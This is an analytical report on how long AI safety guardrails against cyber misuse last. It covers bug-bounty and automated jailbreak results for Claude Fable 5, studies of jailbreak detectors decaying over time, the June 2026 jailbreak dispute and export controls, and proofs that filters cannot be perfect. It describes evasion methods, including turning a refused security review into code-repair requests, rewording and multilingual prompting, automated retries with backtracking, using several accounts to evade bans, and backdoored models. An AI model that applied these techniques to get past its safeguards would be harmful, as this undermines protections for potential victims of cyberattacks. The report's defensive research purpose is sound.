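In a public bug bounty, participants made about 100,000 attempts to break Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to Anthropic figures reported in SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. They found two jailbreaks that worked only for specific tasks, but no universal one. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that outside testers also found no universal jailbreak on long agent tasks.

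The rule of three also applies to hours. If every hour had the same chance of success, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours would imply, at 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least 330 hours on average. This figure can't be compared fairly with the UK institute's six or seven hours for other systems, because bounty participants may be less skilled than the institute's specialists, and many of them may have spent part of the 1,000 hours repeating the same early steps.

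Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that attempted offensive cybersecurity tasks over up to 400 turns. Whenever the safeguards blocked it, it could go back to an earlier point, which a person can sometimes do by editing a conversation. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the tasks were mostly simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones. Fable 5 let some harmful work through even though it had no known universal jailbreak at launch, which is possible because the two tests measure different things.

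For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. That claim depends on how the company rates severity, so it differs from finding no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also widened the safety margin because the new model was more capable at cybersecurity. It says the safeguards still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but it counts only unintended blocks as false positives. Blocking a harmless request inside the wider margin is intended, so a programmer doing legitimate work might not notice the improvement.

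OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol despite the 59%, probably because OpenAI's figure describes refusals by the model itself, while FAR.AI attacked the whole system, including its classifiers. OpenAI's tests may also use more difficult attacks. A customer who saw only one of these results would get a very different impression of the product depending on which one it was.

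OpenAI also tested Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds and with new automated attacks. Rerunning old jailbreaks is useful because a new model can bring back a weakness that the company had fixed in the previous one. But it provides little evidence of how well the model would resist attacks that nobody has found yet.

The calendar time before someone publicly breaks a guardrail is harder to establish. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic did not consider it a real jailbreak. The guardrail either failed almost immediately or survived that attempt, depending on who is right.

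### How detectors decay

A guardrail can become less effective even if nobody changes it, because the attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks came mostly from websites and forums where people shared them. The researchers used visitors' votes on one of these websites to estimate which jailbreaks were popular each day.

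Researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The people who wrote these jailbreaks were trying to get past chatbots and knew nothing about this detector. Attackers trying to evade it would probably have made the miss rate rise faster.

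Each week, the researchers retrained the detector on new requests that it had labelled itself. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Retraining on labels from people did no better. In the final month, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining.

This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly and the detector started with a full month of human labels. When Piet and colleagues started it with only one week of human labels, it later trained on its own mistakes. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks it caught in that experiment, with the threshold set to flag 0.3% of harmless requests.

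| How often the researchers retrained it | With new labels from people | With its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 99.8 | 97.3 |
| Every month | 99.8 | 95.6 |
| Every two months | 99.6 | 95.5 |

An unchanged detector caught 95.5%, so retraining the detector every two months on its own labels did not improve it. A company that saves money on labelling this way may therefore have a recently retrained detector that is no better than the original.

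Retraining the detector also did little against new kinds of attack. The researchers tested it on two automated attack methods that were absent from the data. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% from one method and 14% from the other.

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that identifies jailbreaks by their effect on the model. When a model gives a harmful answer, this system replaces the harmful question in the prompt with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful prompts from one of the two new methods and 79% from the other, and its performance didn't decline over the ten months. But it flagged 1% of harmless requests, which the researchers consider too many for automatic retraining. They suggest using it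 to alert human analysts to new threats.

The study is a limited guide to coding models in 2026 because its jailbreaks are old, cover many kinds of harm and fit in a single message. The researchers left out multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks for one specific purpose, which may change at a different speed. The results are better evidence that a fixed detector gets worse over time than of how fast a current one would get worse.

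### Keeping a guardrail in repair

The method in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) can help a company decide when to retrain its detector. It monitors incoming attacks and gives a warning when they have changed enough to justify recalibrating the detector. It does not require data on whether any of the attacks succeeded. An ordinary detector continues to screen each prompt.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes software agents that watch a production guardrail's traffic for new jailbreaks and for harmful subjects the guardrail doesn't yet cover. Once they have a confirmed case, they update the guardrail largely without human help. Six rounds of updates dealt with three jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects. The guardrail is a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so retraining it takes far less computation than retraining the main model.

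Retraining a detector to handle new examples may still leave it open to deliberate evasion. In a three-year test of malware detectors, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that new examples and deliberate evasion were largely separate problems, and that the usual remedy for either one was not enough by itself.

Piet and colleagues write that a company can repair a separate classifier much more often than the model itself, whose built-in refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Outside testers can help start a repair. The UK institute gives its findings to the companies, and Davies told The New York Times that the companies try to fix the problem and report back. The newspaper doesn't say how long this takes.

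The UK AI Security Institute points out that developers can't fix a jailbreak in an open-weight model after release, because they no longer control the copies people have downloaded.

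## When a guardrail counts as broken: the Claude Fable 5 dispute

Measuring a guardrail's durability requires a rule for deciding when it has failed. There was no agreed rule in June 2026, and the resulting dispute cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations |
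| Within two days | A hacker claims to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic disputes it |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury secretary about a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department puts export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
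| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

### The first claim

The hacker, who uses the name Pliny the Liberator, posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It added that the hacker had only bypassed the model's own refusals, which does not affect the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse.

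The point about classifiers is true, but it matters only if the classifiers correctly let those answers through. That depends on how harmful the answers were, which only Anthropic had checked. Opus 4.8 could plausibly have written some of them, since it answers the requests that Fable's classifiers catch.

The security expert Bruce Schneier took the opposite view. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) states flatly that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks and does not discuss what the answers contained. By that standard, a guardrail has failed once the model gives any answer the guardrail should have stopped.

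### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 the same week. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak it had found. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned the jailbreak on a call about another subject with White House officials, who suggested he tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent the same day, but also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

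Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request. In its public statement, Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

The most detailed description of the research comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and with whom Anthropic shared the report. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code. They then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several steps, some manual.

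A script that tests a repair often tries to trigger the flaw, so it can also show an attacker how to exploit that flaw. This may explain why people described the same research so differently. Moussouris saw ordinary defensive work. Anthropic first mentioned only some minor, previously known vulnerabilities, but added on June 30 that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, called that code an exploit. The experts who scored proofs of concept for Saebo and colleagues also had trouble agreeing on which ones were risky.

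### The government's case

The government never published a detailed explanation. Its June 12 letter required Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign national access to the two models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

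Officials explained more to the press. According to Herrera and Nolan, they maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official added that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. At least five companies besides Amazon had called the administration, though Axios doesn't report what they said.

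The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes and was given no details of the threat.

The argument for caution is reasonable. Fable 5 refused a task and then did much of it when the researchers described it differently, which suggests that the guardrail depended partly on wording. Officials who saw this happen with easy flaws had no assurance that it wouldn't happen with difficult ones, so a short pause might have seemed much less harmful than an attack on a bank.

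The order is weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was, because the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, partly because Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos. The administration had also fought with Anthropic over military use of its models. Senator Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order.

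### Anthropic's reply and the outside experts

Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It found that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. The company pointed out that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and that it had said at launch that people would probably find narrower ones. It argued that no leading developer could release anything if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model.

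These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report did little harm, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. The researchers had used known or planted flaws, which other models may be able to find because they are easy. To learn whether the technique could unlock Fable's unusual abilities, someone would have to try it on flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

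Most of the outside experts quoted in the press sided with Anthropic, and dozens signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. Moussouris argued that defenders need a model that can repair flaws, explain the repairs and test them, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. However, she believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, which would mean the other signatories judged the order without seeing the main evidence.

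The disagreement becomes clearer when each standard for "broken" is applied separately.

| Standard for "broken" | The hacker's screenshots | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave an answer that Anthropic meant to block | Disputed | Yes |
| The answer gave more help than weaker models could | No, according to Anthropic | No, according to Anthropic's tests |
| One technique unlocked most harmful requests | Anthropic says no | No evidence of this |

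Anthropic's description changed in a way that supports the "Yes". According to Axios, Anthropic officials told the government on June 12 that the report did not show a flaw in Fable's safety systems. By June 30, the company was calling the technique a bypass, though a minor one that reached only into the safety margin. A fair reading is that the guardrail failed at a task Anthropic had set for it, but the failure did little damage.

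### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had taken offline a model whose original safeguards its own testers rated very highly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that, in addition to the repair, Anthropic agreed as part of the settlement to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity.

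The 99% figure describes one technique that Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier. Suppose attackers know five techniques, each working half the time, and a repair cuts one technique's success rate to 1%. The average success rate falls from 50% to about 40%, but an attacker who switches to any of the other four still succeeds half the time. The retrained detector that Piet and colleagues tested had the same limitation, since it missed most of the successful prompts from new automated methods.

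The figure also doesn't show how well the classifier distinguishes attackers from programmers. A classifier that blocked every request to repair code would also block this technique more than 99% of the time. Blocking harmless requests is a real danger here because Anthropic's own list of benign uses includes fixing simple or already identified flaws, which is close to what Amazon's researchers asked for. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

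Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would only make the model worse for defence. The extra false alarms support part of that prediction. In a later post, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power, while the flaws stay in the software for someone else to find.

### The claim of July 2026

Another jailbreak claim appeared within days of Fable's return. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) describes posts by the security researcher Vitto Rivabella, who reported getting past the new defences by rewording prompts and changing the context many times. Rivabella found the protections less effective in some less common languages. The model's answers covered subjects including disinformation and potentially harmful material.

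If accurate, this would be a broader failure than the one in Amazon's report. But Red Hot Cyber presented the story as online rumour, called the result only partially successful and cited no confirmation from Anthropic or an independent tester. Rivabella also described the system as still hard to jailbreak consistently. As of August, Anthropic's announcement of the model's return recorded no further suspension. The claim is still unconfirmed, and it provides little evidence about malicious code because most of the reported examples concern other subjects.

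### A scale for severity

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a common scale for grading jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below it. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

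| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
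| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The grader scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the grader stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level.

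A grader can raise the provisional level but never lower it. The grader may raise it for a single disastrous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, because a technique that produced it only once would get a low score for breadth. The grader may also raise it when no repair is likely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous combined with other known weaknesses. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

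Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and gotten it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would be high, so the grader would go on to the other axes and give the jailbreak a serious rating. If someone got the same output from a jailbroken model today, the capability gain would be zero, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

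Amazon's finding would also stop at the first axis, capability gain, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. An official who believed the technique unlocked dangerous abilities would give it at least one point on that axis and continue to the next. Using the scale would have shown both sides which claim they needed to test, though it would not have settled the dispute in June.

The scale is also hard to apply cleanly to repeated attempts. Anthropic's first outline gave low scores for ease to jailbreaks that need many retries, because they take more human effort. But software can now make the retries, as it did in the automated attack that broke an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. Once built, such a tool may take very little human effort to run again, so two careful graders could give that attack quite different scores.

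### Should a developer grade its own failures?

Anthropic has some advantages as a grader. Unlike an outsider who sees only screenshots, it can read the logs, run the model without its classifiers and check which model wrote an answer.

But a low grade also saves the company money and embarrassment, and the rule against lowering a score doesn't remove the incentive to grade low. The rule applies only after the grader has scored the axes, and most of the judgement goes into those scores. Changing capability gain from one to zero cancels everything else. The grader also chooses which weaker models to use for comparison, how many attempts they get and how much help counts as "the same".

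In June, Anthropic ran the comparison, reported the result and chose the outside expert who saw Amazon's report. Nothing suggests that the result was wrong, and Moussouris staked a professional reputation on a similar view, but outsiders who doubted it could not repeat the test. Government grading wouldn't obviously be better, since the government had its own quarrel with Anthropic, and competitors have an interest in rating one another's failures as severe.

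It would be better if the developer proposed the scores and published the comparison, and an independent tester with access to the technique repeated the comparison. Parts of this already exist. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it has promised to notify the government about significant ones. Neither measure lets anyone outside the company change a score.

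Outside commentary has mostly supported the idea of a scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares such a scale to the scores security teams have long used to decide which software flaws to fix first, and argues that jailbreaking needs a standard measure of severity because nobody will ever fully solve it. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described its proposal as an early draft on its page.

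### What a moving baseline hides

Comparing what a jailbreak enables with what other available tools already allow makes sense if the aim is to estimate harm. A victim is hardly safer because one model refuses to find a flaw that ten others will find. A developer that treated every such jailbreak as an emergency would also spend its time blocking work that defenders need.

A technique's severity score can fall while the guardrail stays just as weak. Suppose a technique gets past a classifier nine times in ten, and a rival developer then releases an unguarded model with the same abilities. The technique drops to CJS-0, but it still works nine times in ten. If the original developer then puts the same classifier around a much more capable model, the technique may matter a great deal. A CJS-0 rating is therefore a poor reason to leave the weakness unfixed, and testers should try the technique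 again on each new model.

A moving baseline also lets the least careful company influence everyone's scores. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested models for Scale AI on 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, while every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time and the best two less than 1%. If the open-weight model sets the baseline, jailbreaking one of the best two closed models to get the same help does not count. That may be an accurate estimate of the added harm, but it does not measure the quality of the guardrail.

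Oathout and colleagues score the user's request separately from the model's response, and also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Developers could similarly publish two figures for each jailbreak technique, showing how often it gets past the guardrail and how much harm the answers could do. In June, the first figure would have shown the government whether Amazon's technique worked reliably, and the second would have helped in assessing Anthropic's argument about weaker models.

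They also advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start. Anthropic published its detailed list of what Fable's classifiers should block only after the model had returned to service. It later moved the boundary, writing in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the new model would allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A security review like the one Fable 5 refused in Amazon's test may now be permitted. If so, a tester who repeated the experiment on Fable 5.1 would have no refusal to get around.

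## The argument that every guardrail will fail, and the replies

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Its record lends support to a general argument that no guardrail can stop a determined attacker:

1. People can request a harmful function, and write the code for it, in endlessly many ways.
2. A filter has limited information and limited computing power when it judges a request or an answer.
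3. An attacker can try again and learn from each result.
4. One success is enough.
5. Therefore an attacker who persists will get through.

A filter here means any program that decides what to let through, including providers' classifiers. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, uses part of this argument to explain that researchers have published far more attacks than defences because an attacker needs to find only one path that works.

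The conclusion that every guardrail will fail has no time limit, so it would be equally true of a guardrail that lasts ten minutes and one that lasts ten years. The premises therefore matter mainly for what they imply about the attacker's time and effort.

### Endless variety and perfect detection

Harmful programs come in endless variety. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, pointed out that a virus is still a virus if someone inserts harmless statements between its necessary ones, and there is no practical limit to how many they can insert.

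But variety alone doesn't defeat a filter. There are infinitely many even numbers, yet you can identify every one by its last digit. Hortea and colleagues needed only a few text patterns to catch all 200 versions of their program. The argument works only if no test can flag every harmful program without also flagging harmless ones. Cohen proved that no such test exists for viruses, and an older result, Rice's theorem, covers program behaviour in general.

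Cohen's proof supposes that there is a perfect detector, which can read any program and always correctly determine whether it is a virus. An opponent could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector labels it harmless, and does nothing if the detector labels it a virus. Either label would be wrong, so a perfect detector can't exist. Cohen used the same method to show that no program can always determine whether two versions of a virus are functionally equivalent.

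Rice's theorem, from 1951, shows that if a question about what programs do has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no method can answer it correctly for every program. For example, no method can always tell whether a program ever sends a password to a stranger. A simple search can tell whether a program contains the word "password", because that question is about the program's text rather than its behaviour.

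Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, explains the link to Alan Turing's 1930s proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose someone takes any program, makes sure it can do no harm itself, and adds a harmful step at the end. The harmful step happens only if the original program stops. A perfect detector of harm would therefore also reveal whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

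These proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real computer, a tester could in principle run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would mean it was in an endless loop. This is impractical because even a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

The bigger limitation is that the proofs rule out only perfect detectors. A detector that misjudges one program in a billion counts as imperfect, as does one that misjudges half of them. Evans points out that the theory doesn't rule out a detector that is right nearly all the time. Cohen also wrote that for any particular virus there is a scheme that can detect it, just as for any particular scheme there is a virus that can evade it. The self-contradicting program in Cohen's proof also needs to run the detector, and a provider can keep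 its classifier on its own servers.

Spinellis, a computer scientist, studied a task closer to what antivirus products do: recognising mutations of a known virus of limited length. This is possible in principle, but Spinellis proved that doing it reliably is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof uses a virus whose successive versions work through every possible solution to a logic puzzle, so a reliable detector would have to solve the puzzle. A detector that flags anything with the virus's general form does not have to solve it. Such a detector raises a few false alarms, but its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the file.

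### What a filter cannot see

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied Rice's theorem to language models to show that no filter that permits or blocks programs according to what they do can be right about every program. They acknowledged that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, so they added a result that holds for texts of limited length.

The argument concerns a filter that checks only the model's answers. Suppose a user tells the library's chatbot to write "It is raining in Lisbon" if the heroine dies and "It is sunny in Lisbon" if she lives. The answer looks like an ordinary weather report. With a suitable code, any permitted text could stand for a forbidden one, so a filter that must block every text with a possible forbidden meaning has to block everything. If it lets any text through, it has no consistent basis for blocking others.

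The proof assumes that the model can follow any such encoding instruction correctly and that the filter doesn't know the encoding, but neither is always true. Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks that disguised the model's answers also made the model much less accurate. The proof's strictest assumption is that a text counts as forbidden whenever some user might be able to decode forbidden content from it. In practice, a sentence about the weather in Lisbon almost never contains a hidden message, so a filter that assumes it doesn't will rarely be wrong.

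Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't cover filters that read the request and the answer together, and that they didn't consider methods that read a model's internal state. Anthropic has since adopted both.

The decomposition argument is harder to answer because it holds even if the filter judges every text perfectly. But the attack works only if the user knows how to fit the parts together and the parts contain something the user didn't already have. A model that lists the letters of the alphabet, for example, has supplied the parts of every forbidden text, but the user learns nothing from them.

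In the most extreme case Glukhov and colleagues consider, the filter permits only two answers, so each answer can carry one bit of information. A 10-kilobyte program contains about 80,000 bits, so retrieving it this way would take about 80,000 answers, a pattern that providers could easily detect by monitoring across queries. The researchers conclude that providers should treat this as a security problem and rely more on access controls and user monitoring.

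### What a filter cannot compute

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, examined filters with less computing power than the models they protect. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes little time to make but a long time to solve. The best-known kind asks for the result of squaring a number over and over:

answer = r^(2^t) mod n

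Here r is the starting number, t is the number of squarings, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The puzzle's maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n.

With n = 35, r = 2 and t = 10, someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with 2 and square ten times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 35 each time. This gives 4, 16, 11, 16, 11 and so on, ending at 16. The maker knows that 35 = 5 × 7, so they can first reduce the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to its remainder when divided by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24. That remainder is 16, so the maker only needs to calculate 2¹⁶ mod 35, which is also 16. The saving is small here but enormous when t is very large. Cryptographers believe that without the primes nobody can skip the squarings or split them among many computers.

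In the proof, the attacker locks a forbidden request inside a puzzle that takes time to solve, then hides the puzzle in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and recover the request. The filter has to run much faster than the model, so it can't solve the puzzle or even detect that the prompt contains one.

In one respect this is a stronger result than Rice's theorem, because the filter fails on all such prompts, not just on an occasional awkward program. But it requires a very unusual model. Ball and colleagues construct one that checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves it and obeys the message inside, which they acknowledge is contrived. An attacker using an ordinary model would have to tell it to look for the puzzle, and a filter could read that instruction.

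Ball and colleagues' theorem proves that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but it doesn't estimate how often the classifiers around a particular commercial model will fail. They reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have later caused real damage, as in the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which someone stole more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, though a single case can't show how often theoretical weaknesses lead to real attacks.

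They also prove several related results:

- If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a published key that the attacker can use, even a filter more powerful than the model can fail. The model has to cooperate with attackers, as it might if someone had built in a backdoor.
- A filter that reads both prompts and answers can fail if an answer's harm shows only in its effects on the world. This assumption is realistic for some code, such as a logic bomb that stays dormant in a sandbox.
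- A filter that rewrites prompts instead of blocking them can also fail. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden request can survive it too.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model are not enough and that the model itself needs good judgement. Their proofs don't rule out that trained refusals, or probes that read the model's activations, could work. Even the model in their main proof has to unlock the forbidden request before it can answer, and a probe might detect the request then.

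### Whether the discoveries of late 2026 change these results

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Neither refutation affects the proofs by Cohen, Rice or Glukhov and colleagues, which don't assume that any problem takes a long time to solve.

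Spinellis's result also stands. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's method solves 3-SAT with n variables in a time that grows roughly as:

2^(c × n × log log n ÷ √log n), for some constant c

This eventually grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed, but still extremely fast. If c were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be about 970,000, only slightly less than the million for trying every combination. The method also does not help with some other well-known NP-complete problems. A reliable detector for mutating viruses therefore remains out of reach in the worst case, and detectors that accept a few false alarms never needed such a method.

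Ball and colleagues' argument depends more on cryptography, because their main proof fails if people can solve time-lock puzzles quickly. In puzzles based on repeated squaring, anyone who could quickly find the two primes whose product is n could use the puzzle maker's shortcut to the solution. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so it is unclear from the announcement whether these puzzles are affected.

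Researchers have also built time-lock puzzles from lattices, grid-like mathematical structures that many newer cryptographic systems use. In November 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed Anthropic's research on lattices in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. Anthropic had found a new quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure, but no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream system. Anthropic's other findings strengthened the case for lattices without that structure. This is encouraging for the lattice-based puzzles, which rely on a version of a standard lattice problem, though the group did not assess the puzzles themselves.

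If every known time-lock puzzle failed, Ball and colleagues would lose the basis of their main proof, but real classifiers would be no better at recognising malicious code.

### Learning from each attempt

Attackers can learn from a model's responses. Of the 34 attack methods that Xu and colleagues list, 24 need repeated feedback from the target. Six of those 24 also need full access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have when the model is hosted, but the other 18 can work through an ordinary connection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tested, many of which had let very few attacks succeed in their original evaluations.

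The provider learns from the attempts as well. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability b. If the attacker keeps going until one or the other happens, then:

chance of succeeding before a ban = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × b)

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and there are no bans, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If 5% of failures lead to a ban, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 29%. If 20% do, it falls to about 9%. These rates are invented, but they show that a provider can make persistence much less effective without noticing every attempt.

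An attacker can respond by opening more accounts. With ten accounts and a 29% chance of success on each, the chance of at least one success is about 97%. If the provider can link the accounts and ban them together, the chance falls back to roughly 29%. A ban's value therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to get another account, and identity checks may help as much as a better classifier would.

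Attackers can also practise on a substitute model, out of the provider's sight. Three of the methods that Xu and colleagues list use a substitute alongside the real target. An attacker can run an open-weight model privately and send the provider only the most promising prompts. Those prompts may not work as well on the real target, but each one reveals less to the provider than a long series of failures would.

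In 1984, Cohen noted that if a detector raised an alarm when suspicious activity passed a threshold, an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it. He suggested varying the threshold so that attackers couldn't easily work it out, which he thought might slow an undetected virus without disturbing ordinary users much. A provider can slow a patient attacker in the same way, because someone who has to stay below a hidden limit can make far fewer attempts each day.

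### When one success is not enough

One successful jailbreak is enough if the attacker needs a single answer, but a larger attack may need several pieces of help, all of which have to work.

Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting usable help with each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. An attacker who can retry each step separately does much better:

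| Attempts allowed per step | Chance of getting one step | Chance of getting all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 8% |
| 2 | 84% | 42% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 72% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 95% |

With no limit on attempts, the attacker would need about eight on average to complete the whole attack. The 8% figure is therefore reassuring only if something limits retries, as bans would. If each failed attempt had a 20% chance of leading to a ban that ended the attack, and retries were otherwise unlimited, the chance of completing all five steps would be 53%.

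The attacker has to be able to tell whether each answer works. Someone who can't may build later steps on a faulty one and discover the problem only at the end. If they then have to start over, ten complete runs give a 55% chance of success.

The steps may not be independent, since a jailbreak that works for one may well work for the next. If it always did, the chance of getting all five steps at the first attempt would be 60% instead of 8%.

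The defender also benefits when an attack needs every step to succeed. If the guardrail cut the chance of success per attempt to 1% for one of the five steps and left the others at 60%, an attacker with three attempts per step would have a 2% chance of completing the attack instead of 72%. The defender would need only one strong block, provided the attacker couldn't get that step elsewhere. But the attacker may be able to write that part by hand, use an existing tool or ask another company's model.

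### Raising the cost or moving the attacker

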